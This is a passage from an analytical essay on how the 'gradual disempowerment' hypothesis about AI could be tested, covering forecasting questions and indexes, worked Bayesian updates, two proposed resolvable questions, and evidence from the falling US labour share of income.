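| Duvenaud, in 80,000 Hours | Survival of what he values | Loss of almost all of it | By 2100, at 70% to 80% | Open AI models that serve their users without enabling terrorism; people remaining indispensable in important roles |
| Turan, Kulveit and others | An index, planned in 2025 | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |
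| Douglas | A set of indicators that he wants others to build | None | Asks what 2028 should look like, without answering | None stated |
| Sahoo | Capacity to contest AI decisions, with several indicators | A level below which recovery fails | 15 to 20 years at his central rates | Implied: institutions that delegate heavily for ten years and lose little capacity |
| *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* | Self-report, predictability and reviewers' response to planted errors | None | None | Implied: reviewers who still catch the errors |

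## Forecasting questions tied to dates and to AI capability

Proponents have not published forecasts for the stages of gradual disempowerment, but Metaculus users have been forecasting related outcomes since 2024. Some of their questions are calendar-indexed and concern whether something will happen by a given date. Others are capability-indexed and concern what will happen within a given time after AI reaches a stated ability or level of use. The distinction matters a lot here because the hypothesis is about what happens to people once AI can replace them, and nobody knows when that will be.

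### What each kind of question loses

A prediction tied to a date can fail just because AI developed more slowly than expected. If people are still here in 2040, Critch, who made a dated forecast of extinction, could say that industry took longer to automate than he expected, and he might be right. A prediction tied to a level of AI capability avoids this problem, but a proponent can postpone it indefinitely by saying that AI is not yet capable enough.

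An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence could be. Suppose someone gives the gradual disempowerment hypothesis a probability of 0.30. Under both this hypothesis and its rival, there is a 0.6 chance that AI able to replace people widely arrives by 2036. If it does, the chance of a measurable fall in human influence by 2036 is 0.5 under the hypothesis and 0.05 under its rival. If it doesn't, there is no fall under either.

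Now suppose it is 2036 and nobody has found a fall. There are three cases:

- Everyone agrees that the capability arrived. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and belief drops to about 0.18.
- Everyone agrees that it did not arrive. Both hypotheses then predicted no fall with certainty, so belief stays at 0.30.
- Nobody can agree whether it arrived. The probability of seeing no fall is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 under the hypothesis and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97 under the rival. The ratio is about 0.72, and belief drops only to about 0.24.

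Not knowing whether the capability arrived therefore reduces the update by almost half, and a proponent who can always deny that it arrived never has to update.

### The questions about life after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, most of which assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. It opened in July 2024 to find out, among other things, how power would be distributed.

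Every question in the series depends on when AGI arrives. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the rules of the site's main question about that date. A single system must hold a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio without being identified as an AI by human judges who ask deliberately difficult questions. The requirements also include assembling a large model Ferrari from written instructions and averaging at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions. These rules are much better than "when AI is capable enough", because strangers could mostly agree on whether a system had met them. The model car is an odd requirement, though, because AI could replace most clerks, analysts and programmers before any robot can assemble one. The five years would then start long after the process that the hypothesis describes had begun.

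The series also has an implied date. In October 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. Five years after that is November 2035, less than two months before the series ends. As recently as March, the median had been September 2032, which would have put the five-year mark in 2037. Even the October forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after October 2036, in which case the questions cannot be answered before late 2041.

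These are the questions closest to human influence, with the latest forecasts found for each:

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Would it separate the hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much democracy will there be? | 13% | 36 | November 2025 | Weakly, because elections can continue while influence shrinks |
| Will an AI company be a military power? | 6% | 59 | November 2025 | Partly, but a Yes would also fit a seizure of power |
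| Will one AI company dominate the world economy? | 6% | 70 | November 2025 | Partly, for the same reason |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 28 | October 2026 | No, but it would show whether AI had replaced people |
| US inequality (Gini index) | 48.7 | 29 | October 2026 | No |
| Will there be universal basic income? | 35% | 94 | March 2026 | No, because both sides can expect it |
| How happy will people be? | 5.18 | 47 | November 2025 | No |
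| Will humans be extinct? | 1% | 168 | October 2026 | Only for the most extreme version |

The democracy question, will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?*, looks the most relevant. Its forecast of 13% seems to be the share of the world's people living in liberal democracies, since a companion forecast of 1.09 billion such people in 2025 is about 13% of world population. If so, forecasters expect AGI to make almost no difference to that share. Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), which asks about 2040, has a higher forecast of 52.5%, presumably because it counts democracies of every kind. Both numbers could stay the same while voters' choices came to matter less, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

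The most dramatic forecast is for employment. The American employment ratio was about 60% in 2025, so a fall to 39.7% would mean that about a third of the people now working no longer were. That would go against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will move into directing and checking AI. But in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the fall in employment is the condition, not the consequence. The informative question would therefore be how much democracy there will be if employment falls to 40%. Someone who expects mass replacement and unchanged democracy has in effect rejected the hypothesis, but we can't infer from the two medians that forecasters hold this view, because different small groups produced them.

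Manifold, another forecasting site, has a question that sounds closer still. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34%. It comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for the questions AI experts would find most informative about catastrophic risk. Very few people have traded on it, though, so the 34% could easily reflect one or two people's opinions.

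### The dated indexes

Metaculus also runs three indexes, each of which combines dated questions into one number from -100 to 100. Whoever creates an index chooses the questions, weights them, and decides whether a Yes raises or lowers the index (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). An index measures a vague idea only as well as the chosen questions represent it.

The AI Diffusion Index has 21 questions about how quickly society takes up AI through 2030. Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* has a forecast of 71.4% for 2029, based on 12 forecasters. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) as "mature" has a forecast of 75.4%, based on three forecasters. Another Metaculus question has a forecast of $78.2 billion for US public spending on AI contracts in 2029, based on five forecasters. Both hypotheses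 allow for high adoption, so none of these questions would distinguish between them. If more people answered them, they would help establish whether the conditions for a test had been met.

Participants at a November 2024 workshop chose the eight questions in the AGI 2030 Readiness Index by imagining that AGI would arrive in 2030 and asking what they would most want to know about the world just before. Each participant had ten points to distribute, and two questions tied for first place. One was about laws requiring companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. Both are worth tracking, but a good score would show that people had tried to protect themselves, while the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about what happens by default. A bad score would fit the ordinary-technology hypothesis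 too, since its defenders also warn that institutions need reform.

The U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which has about 40 questions, is the most closely related of the three to human influence. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, covers the index's first results. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it tracked for 2025 and 2026 had happened. For 2027 and 2028, forecasters gave a 95% chance that at least ten people affiliated with the president receive pardons or commutations, and a 75% chance that a federal court holds part of the executive in contempt.

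Measures of democracy can fall sharply without AI. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which relies on one of the main datasets on democracy, found that its score for legislative checks on the American president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in over a century. Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch in July 2026 rated US democracy at 60 out of 100. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump does. Anyone looking for an effect of AI in this rating would have to separate it from that 23-point difference.

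Suppose the worked example also includes a 0.3 chance that the measure falls for reasons unrelated to AI. Once the capability is known to have arrived, a fall has a probability of 0.65 under the hypothesis and about 0.34 under the rival, so seeing one raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.30 to about 0.45, compared with about 0.81 without the other causes. If there is no fall, belief still drops to 0.18, because the other causes make that result less probable by the same factor under both hypotheses. An index of democracy that is already under pressure from other causes is therefore much better at weakening the hypothesis than at supporting it.

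The choice of questions can also bias an index. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the index's creators wrote its questions in 2025 and then used them to calculate values for 2021 to 2024. They may have favored threats that were new in 2025, which would make the earlier years look better than they were. The post argues that this bias should matter less over time if the questions stay the same.

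### Ability has outrun use

The dated questions would work better if AI's abilities and its use moved together, but in late 2026 they clearly do not. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI solved one in 2026, though top forecasters had put the chance of that happening that year at only 5%.

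The same experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they answered. AI use at work has not jumped as AI's mathematical ability has. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use would have to more than quadruple in about three years to reach the Metaculus forecast of 71.4% in 2029. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

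Governments are adopting AI quickly from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 US agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Many of these are back-office tools, and the count does not measure how many decisions agencies have handed over to AI.

If people still have as much influence in 2028 as they had in 2024, a proponent can reasonably say that AI has not yet replaced many of them, but not that AI was too weak. Someone who predicted in 2024 what would happen "once AI can do original mathematics" would now have to accept that this condition has been met, even though nearly everyone still has the same job.

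In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave respondents scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. They explained that the scenarios described what AI would be able to do, and that regulation or habit might delay its use. An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, and economic growth of 3.5% a year.

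Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the experts' forecasts, according to the survey summary quoted in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the rest came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Nobody seems to have checked whether disagreement about human influence is similar. If it is, the arrival of AGI will not settle it, because people will agree that the capability is here but still disagree about its effects until someone measures them.

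### How to stop a prediction from slipping

The simplest remedy is to fix the capability test in advance and keep to it. Karger and colleagues nearly did this, but they asked respondents to choose whichever scenario fitted best "on balance", which leaves some room for argument. A proponent should also say how long after the test is met the effect should appear. Otherwise they could keep postponing the date.

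Another remedy is to count from when organisations actually replace people with AI, since that is when the mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* start. A proponent can't then reply that AI is not yet good enough, because somebody has already used it to do the work. But organisations choose whether to adopt AI, and those that adopt it first may be the ones best able to control it, in which case good results among them would exaggerate how safe it is for everyone else.

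Testing for a graded response helps with both timing and cause. If replacing people reduces their influence, then influence should fall more in the sectors and countries that have replaced more people, whatever the year. Researchers can test this without agreeing on when AGI arrived, and they get several observations instead of one. In the worked example, three independent countries that passed the threshold with no fall in influence would reduce belief from 0.30 to about 0.06. Real countries buy the same models and copy each other's laws, so they are not independent and the drop would be smaller.

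### How well people forecast politics and culture

All of this assumes that someone can say in advance what each hypothesis predicts about politics, and such predictions have a poor record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves and then AI agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that shifted people's politics, and an internet split into ideological camps. The propaganda was milder than he feared, the split did not happen, and he now says he was probably wrong about persuasion. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, are also roughly on track, but China has not centralised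 its AI companies as the scenario predicted.

Kokotajlo was right about the technology, so late AI doesn't explain why his cultural forecasts missed. In this small case, the capability arrived without the predicted fall in human influence, which is some evidence against the idea that AI quickly takes over culture. The evidence is weak, though, because the forecasts come from one person's scenario, written before anyone had stated the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

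Alexander reports that even the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and he gives the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem as an example. The people who did well had extended the trend lines and believed them, but no comparable trend line exists for whether voters will turn against AI.

AI forecasters may eventually help test gradual disempowerment. Alexander says they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But testing gradual disempowerment requires conditional questions, such as what will happen to democracy if half of all office work goes to AI. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems were improving but probably still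 behind the top human forecasters.

Even a perfect conditional forecast would not show what caused the outcome. Suppose AI spreads fastest in countries whose governments have already stopped listening to voters. A forecaster could then correctly predict less democracy where adoption is high, even if AI had done nothing to reduce it. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes, which they can't do in the real world.

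For now, AI forecasters may be most useful for checking questions. Two companies' systems noticed that a recently serving admiral had announced a run for Congress, which settled a Democracy Threat Index question as Yes while human forecasters still gave it a 7% chance. The systems also found cases that led Metaculus to annul a question about company mergers. The question misstated what two government agencies do, and nobody could have resolved it without nonpublic information.

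### Two model questions

A bet from August 2026 shows how to avoid such trouble. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person, after inflation, rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The terms name the official data series and say what happens if a result is close or the government revises it. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also count only human beings as people, which addresses in advance the counting dispute that worried Duvenaud. The main gap is that the parties have not yet chosen an arbiter.

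The bet is about growth, and people could lose or keep their influence whichever side wins. The two questions below are about influence and are written as carefully as the bet. The first has a fixed date and a graded response.

*Will people's sense of having a say in government fall further in the European countries that adopt AI most?*

- Adoption is the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI, as Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, first publishes it for 2030. The question compares the top third of countries with the bottom third.
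- Influence is the share of people who tell the European Social Survey that their political system allows people like them "some", "a lot" or "a great deal" of say in what the government does.
- The answer is Yes if the average share falls by at least five percentage points more in the top third than in the bottom third, between the 2023–24 survey round and the last round published by 30 June 2036. Otherwise it is No.
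- Both sides use unrounded figures with the survey's own weights, and later revisions do not reopen the result.
- The question is void if fewer than 15 countries have all the figures, or if average adoption in the two groups differs by less than 20 percentage points. An arbiter, chosen before forecasting opens, decides whether any change in wording makes the figures incomparable.

Suppose a question has a 0.4 probability of resolving Yes if the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is true, and 0.1 if the rival is true. A Yes would raise a 0.30 belief in gradual disempowerment to about 0.63, and a No would lower it to about 0.22. The 0.4 is modest because people might lose influence without noticing.

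The second question starts its clock when people have actually lost their place in the economy.

*If a rich country stops needing many of its workers, will its democratic checks weaken within three years?*

- The trigger is the first member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, where employment among people aged 25 to 54 stays at least ten percentage points below its 2025 average for four quarters in a row. Output per person, after inflation, must be above its previous peak in each of those quarters, so an ordinary recession does not count. Both figures come from the OECD.
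- If several countries qualify in the same quarter, the one with the most people counts.
- The measure is V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The answer is Yes if the country's score falls by at least 0.10 more than the median OECD member's does, from the year of the trigger to the third year after it. Otherwise it is No.
- Both scores come from the first V-Dem release that covers the third year, because V-Dem revises its older scores. The arbiter from the first question settles disputes.
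- The question is void if no country meets the trigger by 31 December 2032. The last possible answer therefore comes from V-Dem's 2036 release.

A proponent could not explain a No by saying that AI was still too weak, because the country would be producing more than ever with far fewer people. The comparison with other members also controls for any decline in democracy that they all share. The trigger may well not occur by 2032, especially if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of adoption. A void result would count against the forecast that mass replacement was close, but it would not be evidence for or against the claim about lost influence.

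## Labour's share of income and the problem of older trends

No rich country has lost workers on anything like that scale. In the United States, though, workers' share of what businesses produce fell to a record low in 2026, and this kind of figure is important to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They take two figures as signs that the economy still depends on people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, a share they call stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. They expect labour's share to drift towards zero if AI replaces workers.

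Labour's share of income has been falling since about 2001, and economists had several explanations for the fall before anyone could have blamed AI. The record low is therefore less clearly an early sign of gradual disempowerment than it looks.

### What the share measures

Labour's share is everything employers pay for work, including benefits, divided by the value of what the work produces:

labour's share = (hourly pay × hours worked) / (price of output × quantity of output)

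Labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP), was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest since the series began in 1947. The agency later revised the figure to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

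The level of labour's share depends on the measure. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929. That measure leaves out self-employed people's earnings from their own work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes them by assuming self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. Kulveit and colleagues took their 60% from the Penn World Table, a research database that covers whole economies, so a reading of 52.8% doesn't mean their number has dropped seven points. The database starts in 1950, so it can't by itself support a claim about a century. A prediction that the share would be below 50% by 2032 would already be right on one official measure, while the share on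 another is still almost three points too high.

For the world as a whole, the International Labour Organization estimates that labour's share slipped from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

The latest drop in labour's share in the United States came almost entirely from prices rising faster than pay. Labour's share equals the labour cost of one unit of output divided by that unit's price. In the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while the prices businesses received rose at 7.0%. Over one quarter, that multiplies the share by (1.013 / 1.070)^(1/4), or about 0.986, which would take it from 53.7% to about 53.0%. Productivity grew at a rate of only 1.4%, below its long-run average of 2.1%, and hours worked rose slightly. If AI had been replacing workers in large numbers, we would expect hours to fall or productivity to jump.

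Profits took up the difference, rising by $400.9 billion in that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Pay often lags behind a burst of inflation and then catches up, so some of the drop may reverse.

The following quarter seems to fit an AI explanation better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity growth rose to 3.6% while unit labour costs fell. But productivity growth had also reached 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, before slowing to 0.8% two quarters later. Employers were keeping a larger part of the proceeds, but they still needed staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

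### A decline older than capable AI

Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that labour's share of income stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. It has since fallen about 11 points. The official indexes of unit labour costs and prices, which cover a slightly broader group of businesses, imply that the share was roughly 56.5% in 2017 and 54.6% in 2024. So about two-thirds of the fall had happened by 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out.

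One explanation is that machines have become cheaper. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate output had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since 1975, and attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods such as computers. Their result depends on how readily firms replace workers with equipment. They estimated that when equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5% more of it per worker. Spending on equipment then rises by about 2.5% relative to spending on workers, so labour's share falls. But Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) estimated that American manufacturers would use only 5% to 7% more. They would then spend relatively less on equipment as it got cheaper, and labour's share would rise.

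This explanation is the closest to gradual disempowerment, since it also involves machines replacing people. AI may continue an old process if Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, but if Oberfield and Raval are right, AI would have to be a different kind of machine from earlier ones to have the effect Kulveit and colleagues expect.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) attributes the decline to "superstar" firms. It found that labour's share had changed little at the average American firm, but sales had moved to large, very productive firms, which pay out less of their revenue to workers. Labour's share tended to fall more in industries that became more concentrated. In retail, the four biggest firms' share of sales in a typical industry roughly doubled between 1982 and 2012, to about 30%. A fall of this kind concentrates economic power, which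 should worry proponents, but it doesn't mean that production needs people less. A government could also, in principle, undo it by breaking up firms.

Offshoring would also lower the American share without making human work less necessary, because people elsewhere still do the work. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that greater exposure to imports could explain 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over about 25 years. They also concluded that about a third of the fall in the official share came from how statisticians estimate self-employed people's pay.

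On the most sceptical account, the fall in labour's share comes from a change in accounting. American statisticians used to subtract spending on software and research from output as a running cost. They now count it as investment, which is part of output. Suppose a firm pays 60 in wages and makes 40 in profit after spending 10 on research. Under the old rules, its output is 100 and labour's share is 60%. Under the new rules, its output is 110 and labour's share is 54.5%, though nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found that this change accounts for the whole long-run decline in the American share.

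These estimates can't all be added together, because they come to more than the entire fall. They use different periods and definitions, and the causes overlap (superstar firms often own a lot of software). Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) also found that, after they made countries' accounts comparable, labour's share was fairly stable in most large rich economies other than the United States. A cause common to all these countries, such as cheap computers, can't easily explain that difference.

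Accounting methods matter most when labour's share is used to test for the effects of AI. Companies are spending heavily on software and research, and the way this spending is recorded can lower the measured share before AI has replaced any workers.

### How large a break would be visible

To find AI's part in the fall, researchers can start by extending the old trend and checking whether the share departs from it:

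y(t) = c + d × t + k × after(t) + e(t)

y(t) is labour's share in year t, c is its starting level and d is its yearly change before AI. The term after(t) is zero until AI arrives and then counts the years since. k is the extra yearly change from then on, and a clearly negative k means the decline has steepened. e(t) covers everything else that moves the share. Researchers need to fix AI's arrival date in advance, because anyone who searches a noisy series for a break will probably find one.

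In the American series, labour's share fell from 63.9% to 54.6% in the roughly 24 years to mid-2024, or 0.38 points a year. These years can be treated as the period before AI, since few businesses used it by then. At the same pace, the share would reach about 50% in mid-2036. A fall to that level would therefore match the older trend and would not, by itself, be evidence that AI had lowered labour's share.

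The share also moves around a lot. Since early 2024 its four-quarter change has ranged from a rise of about 0.5 points to a fall of about 1.8, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of roughly 0.8. If such shocks are independent and permanent, their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of time, reaching 0.8 × √12, or about 2.8 points, after 12 years. The old trend is uncertain by about 0.16 points a year, which adds up to 1.9 points over the same period. Combining the two gives a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 1.9²), or about 3.4 points. By the usual rule of two standard deviations, a break from the old trend would stand out only if the share in 2036 were below about 43% or above about 57%.

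To reach 43%, the share would have to fall by almost a point a year, two and a half times as fast as before. It has fallen at about that pace since 2024, but largely because of the price surge. The calculation is crude, since the spread comes from ten overlapping readings. It may also be too pessimistic, because if most shocks fade within about a year, a break of around two points could be enough. Revisions add a little more noise. Hiring Lab reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and a month later the official figure was 53.7%.

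### Comparing exposed and unexposed industries

A single national series can't separate AI from inflation, trade or tax changes that come at the same time. Comparing industries helps, because many of those things affect all of them. The standard design is:

y(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × exposure(i) × post(t) + e(i,t)

- y(i,t) is labour's share in industry i in year t.
- a(i) is a constant for each industry, which allows for the fact that law firms always pay out more in wages than oil refineries do.
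- g(t) is whatever moves every industry alike in year t, such as general inflation.
- exposure(i) is the share of the industry's tasks that AI could do, measured before AI spread.
- post(t) is 0 before AI arrives and 1 afterwards.
- b is the answer, the extra change in labour's share in a fully exposed industry compared with one that AI can't touch.
- e(i,t) is the rest.

For example, suppose AI could do 60% of the tasks in insurance and 10% of those in construction, and after 2023 labour's share falls by four points in insurance and one in construction. The share falls three points more in insurance, where exposure is 0.5 higher, so b is -3 / 0.5 = -6.

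Suppose instead that AI cuts labour's share by five points in both industries. The year term g(t) absorbs the whole cut, so b is zero despite the large change. The method therefore misses an effect on every industry, which is what the gradual disempowerment hypothesis eventually predicts. Early on, b could also be too low for a different reason. If insurance clerks who lose their jobs look for work in construction and push down pay there, the two industries will look more alike and b will understate the effect. Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds can recover some of what g(t) removes, though countries differ in many more ways than industries do.

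The design also fails if exposed industries were already diverging from the others. Suppose labour's share in insurance had been falling half a point a year faster than in construction since 2000. If researchers compare the ten years before AI with the ten years after, the midpoints of the two periods are ten years apart, so the gap grows by five points and b comes out at -10 even if AI had no effect. This could easily happen, because software, publishing and finance are highly exposed to AI and rely heavily on the kinds of intellectual property that lower labour's measured share.

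Researchers can check for an older trend by plotting the gap year by year before AI, or by pretending that AI arrived in 2012 and seeing whether b is still negative. They can also give each industry its own trend, but if AI's effect is gradual, the trend will absorb part of it. The payroll studies of young workers make a similar comparison on a finer scale and have the same problem.

### If disempowerment began before AI

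Some writers think the loss of influence was well under way before AI, and that models like Sahoo's start from a healthier society than the real one. They point to weaker schools, media companies that pursue attention and governments that serve the wealthy. The share of American adults at or below the lowest literacy level, for instance, rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The fall in labour's share of income since 2001 fits this account.

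This continuation version may well be right, but for anyone who holds it, a further fall in labour's share provides very little evidence. Suppose the share drops by another four points by 2036. A proponent might have given that a probability of 0.8, and a defender of the ordinary-technology hypothesis who had looked at the trend perhaps 0.7. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, which raises a belief of 0.30 to only 0.33. We also can't use the fall since 2001 to test this version of the hypothesis, because that fall helped to suggest it.

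A recovery in labour's share while AI spreads would be more informative. It should count against the version in which the process has been running for 25 years and AI speeds it up, and a proponent couldn't dismiss it by saying that the damage had already been done.

One advantage of an early start is that some of the evidence already exists. If people lose political influence as labour's share of income falls, people in countries where it fell sharply between 2001 and 2022 should have lost more influence than people in countries where it was stable. Researchers could check this now. If they found no such pattern, proponents could reply that employers needed their workers throughout and merely paid them a smaller share of the proceeds. That would be a reasonable reply, but proponents would be conceding that labour's share is a poor measure of how much an economy needs people.

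### Must the share fall to zero?

Most economists who model full automation agree that it lowers labour's share, but they disagree about how far. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise at first, because cheap machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks. On this model, ten years of rising wages would not be evidence against the hypothesis.

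Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), derives a labour share of zero without a collapse in wages. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, nobody will pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. This caps the total wage bill, while output keeps growing as people build more computers. If the wage bill stays at $15 trillion while output rises from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, labour's share falls from 50% to 5% even if no one takes a pay cut.

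Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) show how labour's share could hold up for a long time if automation is never complete. When tasks depend on one another, as flying a plane requires both fuel and a pilot, the automated ones become cheap and a larger share of spending goes to the tasks people still do. In their model, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year while labour's share settles at a level above zero.

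Even full automation need not reduce labour's share of income to zero if customers want some work done by people. Suppose people spend 30% of all income on work they would accept only from other people, such as nursing, teaching or live music. Labour's share then stays at 30% or more however good the machines become. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it may shrink as people get used to machines doing this work.

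Implicit alignment depends on which work people do as well as on how much they earn from it, and the hypothesis tends to conflate the two. In the last case, nurses and musicians could earn a third of national income and still have little influence over a government whose tax offices and army run without people.

### Who earns the money and who decides

Labour's share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay. Most of the rest also goes to people, as profits, rent and interest. AI systems can't own shares in companies, so in principle labour's share could fall to zero while people still received all the income. But according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. If pay shrank and nothing else changed, most people would receive very little of the income that replaced it, unless the government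 gave it to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that depending on the state in this way would weaken people politically.

People can receive income from companies without controlling what those companies do. Someone with a pension may own part of a thousand companies without having voted on any of their decisions, and would still receive the pension if AI systems chose those companies' suppliers, staff and investments. Labour's share might also be high at a warehouse or delivery firm where software makes every decision and people do all the lifting and driving. A high labour share is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Measuring how much output a company loses when its staff go on strike would be more informative, because it tests directly whether the company can do without them.

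Consumer spending has a similar problem as a measure. Batten (2026), in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and added 2.3 points to GDP growth. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that consumer spending makes up about 68% of GDP, compared with about 66% in 2000. Labour's share of income fell by 11 points over the same period, so consumer spending's share has not fallen with it. Households spend dividends, pensions and borrowed money as well as pay, and the official figure includes medical care that government programmes buy for them.

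Kulveit and colleagues argue that a falling labour share will reduce what households can buy unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Over the range of labour shares seen so far, the two have been only loosely linked. Consumer spending as a share of GDP is also a poor guide to how much an economy depends on people. In China, household spending is only about 40% of GDP, yet factories have needed hundreds of millions of workers. In the United States, heavy investment in data centres could lower consumer spending's share for a few years without anyone losing influence. The share could also stay at 70% even if people let AI assistants choose everything they buy.

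### Which paths would count

The old trend points to an American labour share of about 50% in 2036, so a share of 48% or 52% that year should change almost nobody's mind. A share still at 53% would be slightly encouraging, but it would be less than one standard deviation above the trend.

A labour share below 43% would be evidence for the economic part of the hypothesis if it lasted after prices had settled, if the share had fallen furthest in exposed industries that had not diverged earlier, and if statisticians had not changed what counts as output. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.35 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.10 under the rival hypothesis that large economic effects will take decades. Seeing the result would then raise belief in gradual disempowerment from 0.30 to 0.60. If it did not occur, belief would fall only to about 0.24.

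Labour's share of world income might give an earlier signal. It fell by just 0.6 percentage points in ten years, and work that moves between countries is still mostly included in it. A drop of four or five points by 2036 would be hard to attribute to offshoring or to one country's superstar firms, though statisticians have to estimate the share for many poorer countries.

Labour's share can count against the hypothesis only if AI is doing much of the work. If AI were doing half of all office tasks in several countries, and labour's share there had held steady or recovered for five years, the claim that AI makes workers dispensable would be hard to defend. Proponents could point to the late collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but they would need to say which remaining tasks were holding wages up and when AI would take them over.

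The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be a collapse in labour's share of income with no loss of influence. For example, the share in some democracy might fall below 40%, and ten years later ordinary people there might still win disputes with employers, change governments and get the laws they voted for.

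## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs: when harmless automation predicts the same data

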